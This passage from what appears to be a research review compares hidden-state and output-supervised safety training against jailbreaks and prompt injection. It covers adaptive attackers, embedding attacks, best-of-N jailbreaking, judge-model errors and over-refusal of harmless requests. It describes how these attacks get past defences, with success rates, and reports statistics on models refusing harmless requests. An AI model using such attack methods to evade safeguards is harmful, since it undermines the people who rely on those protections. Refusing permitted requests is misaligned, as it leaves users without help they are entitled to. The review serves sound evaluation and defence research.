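The position of the same text can change the ranking. Gautam and colleagues took the models from the frustration experiment and gave them biographical facts about five notorious people, such as Hitler and Genghis Khan. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted human values. When the facts came before the question, the starting model scored 52.6, ACT 56.3 and BCT 62.5. When the facts came after it, the starting model scored 77.8, ACT 77.2 and BCT 48.0. BCT raised the score in one order and lowered it sharply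 in the other, which they would have missed by testing only one order.

The paper can't support a comparison between ACT and BCT on ordinary jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues state in a table caption that they didn't evaluate ACT on jailbreaks. But elsewhere they compare another method with ACT on jailbreaks, and a summary table gives ACT the same three average success rates as BCT (25%, 23% and 36%). BCT's averages match its results on the individual models, but the paper reports no such results for ACT, so ACT's row is probably a copying error.

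A second inconsistency concerns the BCT model from the frustration experiment. Its score on the harmful requests in ClearHarm rose from 0.49 to 0.87, which Gautam and colleagues describe once as a rise in successful jailbreaks and once as a rise in refusals. It is therefore unclear from the paper whether the training greatly weakened or greatly strengthened the model's safety.

Gautam and colleagues' BCT was also a weak baseline on jailbreaks. Gemma 3 27B's attack success rate on ClearHarm was 49% before BCT and 51% after. Irpan and colleagues' BCT cut the same model's rate from 76.4% to 11.0% on the same requests, disguised differently. They had at least 830 training pairs for each model, while Gautam and colleagues had 164 for this one. The gap could come from the attacks, the amount of training data or both.

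### Effort and the embedding attack

A low attack success rate can mean that a model has few weaknesses or that the attack is bad at finding them. Let $v$ be the share of harmful requests for which a successful attack of a given type exists, and $s$ the share of those that the search actually finds. Then

$$\text{ASR} = v \times s.$$

Suppose two models are equally vulnerable, with $v$ at 80%. If the attack finds 90% of the weaknesses in the first model and 25% in the second, the measured rates are 72% and 20%, and the second model looks much safer because the attack is poorly suited to it.

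One of the three attacks that Zou and colleagues added was an embedding attack, which succeeded 15.7% of the time against the rerouted Mistral and 9.6% of the time against the rerouted Llama 3. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised both rates to 100% by making a few simple changes to the attack.

Schwinn and Geisler had reason to suspect the original numbers. In other areas of machine learning, an attacker who can change a model's numerical inputs without limit should always succeed, so a success rate below 10% under such an attack more likely reflected a weak attack than a strong defence. They also checked a sample of the judge model's verdicts by hand and concluded that the judge had probably not overstated the result.

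This version of the attack also reached a 100% success rate on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and an earlier Mistral 7B, none of which has circuit breakers. Because the attack succeeded on every model, the result doesn't show that rerouting is worse than refusal training, but it removes the evidence from this attack that rerouting is better.

Schwinn and Geisler call the embedding attack unrealistically strong for proprietary models, whose users can send only text, and consider it relevant mainly to models with public weights. They recommend it as a sanity check on claims of robustness.

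If every model scored 100% under the embedding attack, the ten-condition average would be 37.1% for R2D2 and 18.2% for the rerouted Mistral. Schwinn and Geisler didn't test R2D2, but even with its original score its average would be 31.7%, well above those of the rerouted models. The ranking stays the same, but changing the score for this one attack raises the rerouted Llama 3's average from 3.8% to 12.9%. Nobody in this exchange examined the other nine conditions as closely.

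The result also bears on Zou and colleagues' argument that output supervision leaves a model's harmful states within an attacker's reach. An attacker with the weights and a good search can evidently still get harmful answers after rerouting. Rerouting may make those answers harder to get, which would be a real benefit, but it differs from refusal training in degree.

More effort might also expose weaknesses to ordinary text. Schwinn and Geisler mention that other evaluators were finding human-written jailbreaks that worked on circuit breakers. In Zou and colleagues' test, human-written jailbreaks never succeeded against the rerouted Llama 3, but those prompts came from an existing collection whose writers couldn't have had circuit breakers in mind. Rando and colleagues note that people still find worse inputs for language models than automated searches do, while the reverse is true for image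 classifiers. An automated attack on a language model therefore gives a lower bound on its vulnerability, and the gap between that bound and the true value may differ between the arms.

### ACT and BCT under an adaptive attacker

The usual remedy for uneven effort is an adaptive attack, one optimized against the model under test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that a defence should face an attacker trained directly against it, and described stronger adaptive attacks that get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Shah and colleagues cite this argument and applied it to ACT and BCT.

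Both methods were applied with identical pairs of prompts to five models that write out their reasoning before replying: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. A separate attacker was then trained for each defended model. The attacker was another language model, which wrote attack prompts and learned from how well each one worked on that target.

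Their static and adaptive tests count success differently. The static jailbreak test uses one prepared prompt for each of 98 harmful requests. In the adaptive test, a request counts as broken if any of 40 attempts succeeds. If every attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

When $p$ is 2%, a single attempt breaks 2% of requests and 40 attempts break 55%. A higher adaptive score can therefore come from repetition as well as from better prompts. Repetition doesn't bias the comparison between ACT and BCT, because both faced the same number of attempts.

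The table gives their jailbreak results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Without a defence, the static attacks succeeded on 12% to 74% of requests and the adaptive ones on 88% to 100%.

| Model | ACT, static | BCT, static | ACT, adaptive | BCT, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.5% (1.8–10.8) | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 1% (0–6) | 1% (0–6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 18.4% (12.0–27.2) | 0% (0–4) | 30% (22–40) |
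| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4% (0.7–7.7) | 51.0% (41.3–60.7) | 14% (8–22) | 36% (27–46) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 11.2% (6.4–19.0) | 14.3% (8.7–22.6) | 33% (29–37) | 57% (53–61) |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0% (0.2–5.5) | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 0% (0–4) | 15.3% (9–24) |

Adaptive attacks succeeded less often against ACT than against BCT on four models, and equally often on GPT-OSS-20B. On Qwen3-8B the success rates were 0% for ACT and 30% for BCT, a difference far too large to be chance. Under static attacks, BCT had the lower remaining success rate on GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning, although Shah and colleagues write that ACT's was uniformly lower. The intervals overlap on both models, so these two results are closer to ties than to wins for BCT.

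Some of the adaptive attack scores appear too low. On Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, the adaptive attacker succeeded on 36% of requests, while prepared prompts succeeded on 51%. An attacker that gets 40 attempts and trains against the target should do at least as well as prepared prompts, so this one evidently missed many weaknesses. A reasonable correction is to take the higher of the two scores for every model. By that measure, ACT still does better than BCT on four models and worse on GPT-OSS-20B, where attacks succeed on 4.5% of requests with ACT and 1% with BCT.

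The gap between BCT and ACT on Phi-4-reasoning depends on which requests are counted. Shah and colleagues trained each attacker on 15 requests, then tested it on those and 85 others. Against BCT, the attacker succeeded on 67% of the 15 training requests but only 6% of the 85 new ones. Against ACT, it succeeded on 0% of both sets. The difference between the methods on the new requests is six points, with overlapping intervals.

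The intervals for Gemma also look too narrow. Both rates come from 100 requests, which would give intervals of about 25% to 43% for ACT and 47% to 66% for BCT. These still don't overlap, so the conclusion for that model stands.

### Prompt injection

Shah and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that the model is processing for someone else, such as an email it has to summarize. They trained on 500 attack pairs and 500 harmless prompts. They ran static attacks on three benchmarks and an adaptive attacker on one of these, AlpacaFarm. An attack on AlpacaFarm succeeds if the reply begins with a word the attacker planted, so a judge model's errors can't affect the score.

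| Model | ACT, static | BCT, static | ACT, adaptive | BCT, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 27.6% | 37.0% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 2.5% | 59.3% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 1.0% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.0% | 3.1% | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 17.8% | 49.5% | 42.6% |

Under static attacks, both methods appear to have nearly solved the problem on the two Qwen models and Gemma. The adaptive attacker succeeded on more than half of the examples for all six combinations of model and method, and on almost all of them for Gemma. Shah and colleagues give slightly different adaptive figures for Gemma and Phi-4-reasoning in a second table, including 100% for both methods on Gemma. On Qwen3-8B, the two defences would have looked equally good under static attacks alone, although one held up far better against the adaptive attacker.

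On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better than ACT under static attacks but worse under the adaptive attacker. Static attacks succeeded less often against BCT on all three benchmarks, with the widest margin on Open-Prompt-Injection (4.4%, compared with 29.6% against ACT). On AlpacaFarm, the benchmark used for the adaptive test, the success rate against BCT rose from 27.6% under static attacks to 57.4% (interval 48.0 to 66.3) under the adaptive attacker. The rate against ACT was 39.3% under static attacks and 37.0% (28.5 to 46.4) under the adaptive attacker. Static attacks favoured the output-supervised method here, while the weak embedding attack in the circuit breakers paper favoured the hidden-state one.

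BCT did better than ACT on Phi-4-reasoning even under adaptive attack, but the intervals overlap. BCT also cut the model's accuracy on the ordinary tasks in Open-Prompt-Injection from 69.6% to 6.7%, compared with 66.8% after ACT. Shah and colleagues found other settings that preserved BCT's accuracy, but these weakened its defence against the adaptive attacker.

### The price of ACT's lead

In the jailbreak experiment, ACT made models more robust than BCT did, but it also reduced their general ability more. All five models lost more MMLU accuracy after ACT than after BCT, with average losses of 5.0 and 1.7 points. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 83.1% to 75.2% with ACT. MMLU doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming, so either method could harm usefulness more than these scores show.

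The injection experiment shows a similar pattern on GPT-OSS-20B, the model on which the winner changed. Accuracy on ordinary Open-Prompt-Injection tasks fell by 16.7 points with ACT and 2.8 with BCT, although BCT lost slightly more on MMLU. A developer who expects adaptive attackers might accept ACT's larger drop, but in a comparison of training signals the gap suggests that the two arms were trained with different strength.

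The tuning also favours the hidden-state side. Shah and colleagues adjusted the size of ACT's trainable matrices for each model, looking for the largest change that didn't make the model's text unstable, but they used one recipe for BCT on all five models. They explain that BCT is slightly more stable and so needed less adjustment. That is reasonable for choosing a working setup, but it means they pushed ACT close to its limit on every model and didn't do the same for BCT. Using identical prompts and attackers can't correct this.

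The adaptive attacker was also limited to sending text, and Shah and colleagues warn that attackers with direct access to the model's gradients might get past both defences. One of their experiments gives some idea of the risk. They found a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B that ACT training had shifted, and reversing the shift cut the model's refusal rate on jailbreaks from about 95% to 1.2%. The same kind of edit hardly affected Gemma 4, which still refused 98%, so this weakness may not be general. They ran no equivalent test on the BCT models.

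### Why ACT did better than in earlier work

Irpan and colleagues used only static attacks, on models that answered without long reasoning, and found BCT much stronger than ACT against jailbreaks. Several differences between the studies could explain why Shah and colleagues found the reverse.

Adaptive attacks explain at most part of the change. ACT was already far ahead under static attacks on both Qwen models, so a study without adaptive attacks would have found the new ranking there too. But on Phi-4-reasoning, ACT's lead appeared only under adaptive attack, as it did for prompt injection on GPT-OSS-20B.

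A more specific reason to expect BCT and ACT to differ in models with long reasoning is that BCT trains the model to reproduce its safe reasoning and the refusal that follows, while ACT acts on the few tokens just before the reasoning begins. Shah and colleagues tested whether this matters by giving the defended models a jailbreak prompt and replacing their reasoning with text from the undefended model that argued for complying. All five models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the five trained with BCT complied. BCT's refusals seem to depend on the reasoning that leads up to them, a weakness that models without long reasoning can't have.

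This result doesn't necessarily contradict Gautam and colleagues' finding that ACT couldn't defend against prefill attacks, which place text at the start of the reply, because the two studies used different training data. Gautam and colleagues trained ACT on prefill attacks, which don't change the activations that its loss compares. Shah and colleagues trained it on disguised requests, which do change those activations because the disguise comes earlier, in the prompt. Shah and colleagues' prefill test also kept the disguise in the prompt, so the ACT models had a cue they had learned to handle.

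The amount of training data is another possible explanation. Shah and colleagues used about 100 pairs for each model, while Irpan and colleagues used between 830 and 1,330. BCT might need more examples than ACT, which would explain why static attacks still succeeded on 51% of requests on Qwen3-1.7B. However, Han and colleagues trained a BCT-style baseline on 100 requests and found static attack success rates of 4% or less on three models, so 100 can be enough in some set-ups.

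Both teams applied ACT only to the shared ending of the two prompts, so the supervised positions alone don't explain much of the difference in their results. The attacks that come before that ending may matter more. Irpan and colleagues suggested that ACT struggled because their long jailbreak templates made it harder to keep the activations consistent. Shah and colleagues trained mostly on rewritten versions of the request. Their static test and the examples that guided their adaptive attacker were of the same type, so ACT's task may have been easier in both training and testing.

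A difference in training strength fits the reversal between the two studies best. ACT left static attack success rates of 52% to 72% on the three newest models in the earlier study and at most 11.2% in the later one, so most of the reversal comes from ACT improving and only some from BCT getting worse. ACT also refused fewer harmless requests than BCT in the earlier study, but lost more general ability than BCT in the later one. Training ACT harder would produce both changes. If BCT had been trained until it also lost five points on MMLU, some of ACT's lead under adaptive attack might have disappeared.

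## Judge models and incoherent replies

An attack success rate depends on the judge as well as on the model and the attack. If a judge makes the same mistakes on every arm, those mistakes have little effect on the comparison. But hidden-state training can change the kind of text a model writes, so a judge may make more mistakes on one arm than on another.

### Four kinds of reply

Suppose a user asks for an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords. A harmful answer contains the email or a real attempt at it. A refusal declines the request. An incoherent reply is meaningless text, such as one phrase repeated up to the length limit. A harmless answer makes sense and doesn't decline, but gives an attacker nothing useful. It might explain how to spot fake emails, or ask what the email is for.

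Most judges output a single yes-or-no label. Some check for a refusal and count every other reply as a successful attack, while others check for harmful content.

| Reply to a harmful request | Judge that looks for a refusal | Judge that looks for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded |
| Refusal | Attack failed | Attack failed |
| Incoherent text | Attack succeeded | Attack failed, unless the judge errs |
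| Harmless answer | Attack succeeded | Attack failed, unless the judge errs |

Early jailbreak studies searched replies for typical refusal phrases, and Rando and colleagues point out that many evaluations still treat any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. The HarmBench judge instead checks whether the reply is harmful. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* scores replies by whether the judge finds a refusal, so harmless answers count against the model, but it excludes incoherent replies.

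Incoherent text matters more for hidden-state methods like rerouting, whose loss disrupts the activations without specifying a reply, than for output-supervised training, which uses readable text as its target. It matters less for ACT, another hidden-state method, because ACT copies activations that already lead to a sensible reply.

The scoring rule alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rerouted model responds to 100 attack prompts with 4 harmful answers, 10 refusals, 80 incoherent replies and 6 harmless answers. A refusal-trained model responds to the same prompts with 8 harmful answers, 88 refusals and 4 harmless answers. With a judge that identifies harmful answers perfectly, the attack success rate (ASR) is 4% for the rerouted model and 8% for the refusal-trained model. With a judge that counts every reply except a refusal as a successful attack, the rates are 90% and 12%. If the perfect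 judge is used but incoherent replies are excluded, the rates are 20% (4 out of 20) and 8%.

Leaving out incoherent replies penalizes rerouting in a comparison of defences, because it removes the replies in which the method worked as its designers intended. The exclusion makes sense in a study of which prompts break which models.

### When incoherent text counts as safe

A harm judge counts all 80 of the rerouted model's incoherent replies as harmless. That is correct if the only question is whether those replies helped the attacker, but it leaves several things untested.

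An incoherent reply doesn't show whether the model would have refused. Zou and colleagues aimed to redirect harmful activations towards "incoherent or refusal representations", and their attack success rate (ASR) doesn't separate incoherent replies from refusals. A rerouted model can therefore get a perfect score without refusing, whereas a refusal-trained model that stops refusing scores well only if its answer happens to be harmless.

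Under attack, models trained with circuit breakers often begin a harmful answer before their text breaks down. Zou and colleagues found that the collapse came before anything useful, but a yes-or-no verdict on the whole reply can't show how close the answer came. If a ten-step answer collapses after the sixth step, one judge may label it a clear attempt and another may label it gibberish.

Software that detects gibberish has the same weakness. Wertheizer and colleagues combine a small neural classifier with three simple rules, one of which flags any reply that contains the same ten-character sequence at least 15 times. A reply that opens with detailed harmful content and ends by repeating a phrase that often would trigger the rule. The detector is useful for finding models that produce garbled output, including some trained at early layers that had an ASR of 0%, but it can't show whether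 an attacker got harmful content before a reply became incoherent.

A model that gives an incoherent reply to a prompt might give a coherent one if sampled again. Beyer and colleagues criticize the common practice of judging one reply per prompt, generated by always taking the most probable next token. Chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can get different replies. If a prompt gets a coherent harmful answer one time in 20 and nonsense otherwise, a single random reply has a 95% chance of looking safe, but 50 replies have a 92% chance of including at least one harmful answer.

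The best evidence on repeated attempts comes from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They sent several models up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 159 HarmBench requests, and people checked every reply that the judge flagged. After this check, the attack success rate was 52% for the released Llama 3 circuit breaker and 94% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size. In Zou and colleagues' tests, no attack succeeded against the rerouted Llama 3 more than 9.6% of the time.

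The higher rate comes from a different attack with far more attempts, so we can't attribute all of it to random sampling. But it shows that rerouting doesn't guarantee incoherent replies to harmful requests. The model with circuit breakers still held up better than the ordinary model, which supports the claim that rerouting helps, though less than the 2024 results suggest.

Testing only one reply per prompt makes both rerouted and refusal-trained models look safer. Rerouted models benefit more if they more often produce nonsense that varies between samples, but researchers would have to resample both kinds of model to find out. Scoring incoherent text as safe favours rerouting if the claim is that the model refuses harmful requests, but it may be fair if the claim is only that attackers get no help.

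### False alarms and a correction for them

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and label an incoherent or harmless reply as harmful. If it does this more often with replies from rerouted models, the hidden-state method will look less safe than it is.

Let $p$ be the true share of replies that are harmful. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge labels as harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other replies that it wrongly labels as harmful. The measured rate is then

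$$\text{ASR}_{\text{observed}} = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\,(1-p).$$

Suppose 10% of replies are harmful and the judge catches 90% of them, which adds 9 percentage points to the ASR. With an FPR of 2%, false alarms on the other 90% of replies add 1.8 points, and the observed rate is 10.8%. With an FPR of 15%, they add 13.5 points, and the observed rate is 22.5%. If the judge's FPR were 2% on a refusal-trained model and 15% on a rerouted one, the rerouted model would look more than twice as unsafe, although the two are equally safe.

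Rearranging the formula recovers the true share:

$$p = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{observed}} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

For the second model, this gives (0.225 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 10%.

The correction works only if both error rates come from human labels of the tested model's replies to the same attack. Suppose a team measured an FPR of 2% on the refusal-trained model and used it to correct the rerouted model's 22.5%. The result would be 23.3%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

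The correction is also less reliable when the ASR is very low. If the judge had a TPR of 90%, an observed rate of 3.8% would mean that 4.2% of replies were harmful with no false alarms, but that none were with an FPR of 3.8%. Most of the best results for hidden-state training are in this range, so an FPR difference of a point or two can account for all the remaining attacks. Zou and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts by hand in their main experiment, which should have removed most false alarms from the 3.8% they reported for the rerouted Llama 3.

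They also replaced the HarmBench judge where it was unsuited to the task. In the test with software functions, they used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the judge because the HarmBench judge had not been trained on function calls. They labelled the replies in the image experiment by hand.

Human checks matter even more when the attacker gets many attempts, because false alarms accumulate. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of replies and the attacker succeeds when any of 40 replies is flagged, a model that never gives a harmful answer will have an ASR of about 33%.

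### The 43% figure for circuit breakers

Beyer and colleagues cite the *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* experiment as evidence that judges have a higher false positive rate on circuit breakers than on other models. They warn that comparisons without manual checks would be unfair to circuit breakers.

Hughes and colleagues report a "false positive rate" that varies by model. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the replies using the HarmBench grading prompt. For text attacks, the rate was 43% for the circuit breaker, 38% for Cygnet, 6% for the ordinary Llama model and between 1% and 5% for six commercial models. But people reviewed only the replies that the judge flagged, so the 43% seems to be the share of flags that the reviewers rejected. The FPR in the correction formula is the share of all non-harmful replies that the judge flags, which could be far smaller.

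The difference matters because false alarms can make up a larger share of a safer model's flagged replies even when the judge is equally accurate on both models. Suppose each model gives 100,000 replies and the judge wrongly flags 10 from each. If it correctly flags 160 harmful answers from the ordinary model, 6% of that model's flagged replies are false alarms. If it correctly flags only 13 from the circuit breaker, the share is 43%. The published figures would look the same if circuit breakers simply gave fewer harmful answers, so they don't show that the judge is biased against circuit breakers.

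Hughes and colleagues also list the main reasons for the false alarms. Some replies asked clarifying questions, some treated the request as a puzzle to decode, and some were too short or too fictional to be useful. Gibberish isn't on the list. The list covers all the models together, so gibberish could still be a cause for circuit breakers, but the list doesn't support that explanation.

Beyer and colleagues are still right that manual checks matter for the comparison. If people rejected 43% of the circuit breaker's flagged replies and its final ASR was 52%, its ASR before the checks was about 91%. The same calculation gives 100% for the ordinary model. The two models would have looked almost equally easy to break without the checks, which widened the gap from about 9 points to 42.

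However, the checked figure may understate the circuit breaker's ASR. The search generally stopped on a request once the judge flagged a reply, so if people later rejected that reply, the remaining attempts went unused. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some models' rates level off artificially. Had the search continued, the circuit breaker's ASR would probably have been between 52% and 91%.

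*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that judges can mistake gibberish for harm. The researchers edited features inside Gemma 2 9B and labelled its replies for both safety and coherence. One person reviewed 30 replies that had been scored as unsafe and incoherent after a strong edit, and found that all 30 were degenerate text, not harmful answers. Of 30 replies scored as unsafe and coherent after a milder edit, 25 were harmful.

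The result confirms that the mistake occurs, and a judge that makes it would be biased against rerouting. However, the result comes from an edit applied while the model runs, not from hidden-state training, and a sample of flagged replies isn't enough to calculate an FPR. In the earlier example with 80 incoherent replies, wrongly flagging 15% of them would add 12 false successes to the 4 real ones, raising the rerouted model's ASR to 16%, twice that of the refusal-trained model.

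### How accurate the judges are

The HarmBench judge's published accuracy ranges from less than 50% to 88%, probably mostly because the studies chose different replies to label.

*JailbreakBench* (2024) compared six judges with human labels on 200 jailbreak replies and 100 harmless examples. The HarmBench judge agreed with the humans 78.3% of the time. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six evaluation methods on two sets of human-labelled replies. On the first set, which had 400 replies from four older models, the HarmBench judge was 88.3% accurate and the best method, JADES, was 92.3% accurate. JADES splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores each part.

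Mu's second set contains 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, with refusals removed, and 73 were harmful. The judging method from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate on this set, but over a third of the replies it flagged weren't harmful. A judge can have high accuracy because it classifies the many harmless replies correctly, and still inflate the ASR.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit whose corresponding author, Leo Schwinn, also worked on the embedding attack study, reached a much bleaker conclusion. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and kept only the replies that a first judge, StrongREJECT, scored as harmful. People then rated about 6,600 of these from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful.

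The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful. Accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. On plain requests with no attack, for example, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for Gemma 27B. Changing the threshold for calling a reply harmful didn't solve the problem.

Judges that score near chance in this audit may still be accurate on ordinary replies, because the audit includes only cases that one judge had already flagged. This selection leaves out the easy refusals and concentrates that judge's mistakes. Suppose a first judge correctly passes 820 of 1,000 replies and flags the other 180, half of which are harmful. A second judge that gets the same 820 right and guesses on the other 180 will be right 50% of the time in the audit and 91% of the time overall.

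An attack search also selects replies that a judge has flagged, so the near-chance figure is relevant to attacks with many attempts per request. It is less informative about a test with one reply per request, and it can't be used to calculate an FPR or a TPR because nobody labelled the replies that the first judge didn't flag.

The audit also didn't test circuit breakers or any other safety training method. The researchers list this as a limitation and suggest that circuit breakers' meaningless output could make judges even less accurate. That is reasonable, but their data can't show whether it is true or which arm of a comparison the errors would favour.

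Some of the audit's figures are inconsistent. The number of human labels is 6,642 in most places but 6,442 in another. The paper describes 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but by those counts the percentages should be swapped. The paper also reports that replies become rarer as the harm rating rises, which suggests that the counts are right and only 22% of the flagged replies were harmful. Average judge accuracy over all the requests is 57% in the text but 53% in a figure caption. These inconsistencies don't change the main finding, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

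The researchers correct the ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. In one comparison, this moved the attack with many random attempts from the highest ASR to the lowest. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't restore the harmful replies that the judge missed. In the earlier example with an observed rate of 22.5%, precision is 40%, so the corrected rate is 9% instead of the true 10%.

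Precision also depends on how often the model gives harmful answers. With the same judge and error rates, precision would rise from 40% to 86% if half of the replies were harmful. A team that measured precision on an easily broken baseline and applied it to a robust model would therefore overestimate the robust model's ASR. If the hidden-state arm is the safer one, this error would make it look less safe than it is.

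### Levels and rankings

A judge's errors matter for comparing training methods if they differ between arms. A judge that adds the same number of points to every arm does not change the ranking.

Beyer and colleagues studied this with two widely used judges, the HarmBench classifier and a StrongREJECT model based on Gemma 2B. They ran 10 attacks on 25 models with 300 HarmBench requests and collected verdicts on 5,269,564 replies. StrongREJECT gave lower success rates, as they expected given its stricter definition of success. But the size of the gap varied, with biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. It differed even among four models all derived from Mistral 7B.

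Nobody labelled these replies by hand, and some of the attack runs didn't finish, so the experiment shows that the two judges disagree by different amounts on different models, but not which judge is more accurate. This disagreement is still a problem for comparisons of safety training, because the choice between two respectable judges could change the apparent gap between two arms by more than the gap itself.

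Beyer and colleagues did have human labels for a smaller case study of an OpenAI paper, which compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. According to the automated judge, o1 resisted 87.5% of the requests and Claude 78.9%, figures that Beyer and colleagues estimated from a chart. The human labels gave 92% and 90%. The lead for o1 was statistically significant with the judge's labels but not with the human labels.

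According to the correction formula, if the judge caught 90% of harmful replies from both models, false positive rates of only about 6% on o1 and 13% on Claude would be enough to produce the automated scores. Neither model is an example of hidden-state training, but the same difference in false positive rates between a rerouted model and a refusal-trained one could easily determine the result of a close comparison.

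Other evidence suggests that rankings are often more reliable than absolute rates. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) had four judges score the same stored replies. The absolute success rates differed by a factor of two to four, largely because the judges disagreed about replies that contained the outline of an attack without its harmful core, but all four agreed on which of the two conditions was safer.

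*Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a study of defensive training methods, had five judges score a shared pool of 3,200 replies. The judges ranked the training arms almost identically (rank correlations of 0.968 to 1.000), although their scores differed by up to 11.2 points. A different model, Llama 3.3 70B, then re-scored 192,000 replies and significantly reversed none of the 5,005 significant orderings the researchers checked.

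This is good evidence that comparisons can be useful despite judge error. But the same judges disagreed badly about which replies were incoherent. The share of the pool they flagged ranged from 0.03% to 7.16%, and Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was at most 0.364. So rankings that are stable for mostly coherent models may not be stable when one arm often writes nonsense.

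Judges can also agree and still be wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous on several requests for which their verdicts didn't match the human labels. Using several judges is a good way to detect a problem with one of them, but not a mistake they all share. Rando and colleagues describe a related risk, that a defence resembling the judge can score almost perfectly without stopping the harmful replies the judge misses. A team that uses one judge both to select training text and to score the result could give either arm this advantage.

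Human labels have limits too. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, two annotators sorted replies into the four types described above, with a kappa of 0.727. Their agreement was much better than that of the automated judges on incoherence, but they still disagreed about borderline cases. Rando and colleagues note that people without expertise struggle to tell whether instructions for something dangerous would work. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence. For the correction formula, this sample needs to include both replies that the judge flagged and replies that it passed.

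### Is incoherent text an acceptable outcome?

The main argument for accepting incoherent text is that safety training exists to stop people from getting harmful help, and a page of repeated words gives an attacker no more help than a polite refusal does. On this view, penalizing rerouting for how it interrupts a harmful answer would miss the purpose of the training.

This argument holds for a determined attacker if each reply contains nothing harmful before it becomes incoherent and if further samples are no more useful to the attacker. Researchers can check the first condition by reading the opening of each incoherent reply, and the second by sampling each prompt many times.

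The case for counting incoherent replies as safe is weaker for some people who send harmful requests. Someone in distress who asks about methods of self-harm needs to be directed towards help, and gibberish can't do that. Other users may take the nonsense for a technical fault and try again, which gives the model another chance to produce a harmful answer. With a clear refusal, they at least know that the model has declined. Incoherent replies to harmless requests are a further problem.

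Incoherent output could also cause problems when other software acts on it. A refusal is easy for a program to recognize, but a malformed function call might fail or do something nobody intended. Zou and colleagues measured only whether their rerouted model complied with harmful requests to call software functions, so their results don't show how often it produced broken calls.

The comparison is also unfair if a refusal-trained model has to refuse in order to pass but a rerouted model can pass by either refusing or becoming incoherent. The simplest fix is to report all four kinds of reply for both arms. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence against attempts to remove a model's refusals, partly does this by scoring coherence separately from harm, so a low harm score caused by repetition loops or gibberish comes with a low coherence score.

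Incoherent replies are hard to count automatically. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, an automatic check flagged six replies in a pilot sample, none of which an annotator had labelled incoherent. A person can usually recognize a page of repeated words, but a half-coherent answer is hard for both software and people to classify.

Because rerouting causes large changes in the activations, Zou and colleagues suggest that a probe could detect when a circuit breaker has activated, stop the reply and show a message that the request is considered harmful. The user would then see a refusal instead of nonsense, which would answer most of the objections about distressed users and software that can't handle incoherent replies.

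Adding a detector to make incoherent replies acceptable would also make the combined system more like a probe without rerouting, which achieved most of rerouting's reduction in ASR in Zou and colleagues' own test. If developers need the detector anyway, the benefit of rerouting is the protection it adds to the detector's, which is considerably smaller than the gap between the rerouted model and the original.

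## Counting refusals of harmless requests

A model's attack success rate (ASR) falls when training makes the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it also falls when training makes the model refuse more requests of every kind. We can't tell these cases apart from the ASR alone, so it means little unless we also know what share of harmless requests the model still answers.

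### Refusing more of everything

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models on harmful requests and on harmless requests that sound alarming. Models that refused more of the harmful requests usually refused more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). For example, the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57.4% of the harmless requests in the hardest test set. The January 2024 version refused only 12.7% of them, but it also refused only 62% of the harmful requests.

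Cui and colleagues added an instruction to be helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo then refused about 35% more of the harmful requests and about 55% more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large refused about 20% more of the harmful requests and about 10% more of the harmless ones. Reporting only the harmful requests would make the instruction look more successful on GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though it increased refusals of harmless requests much more on that model.

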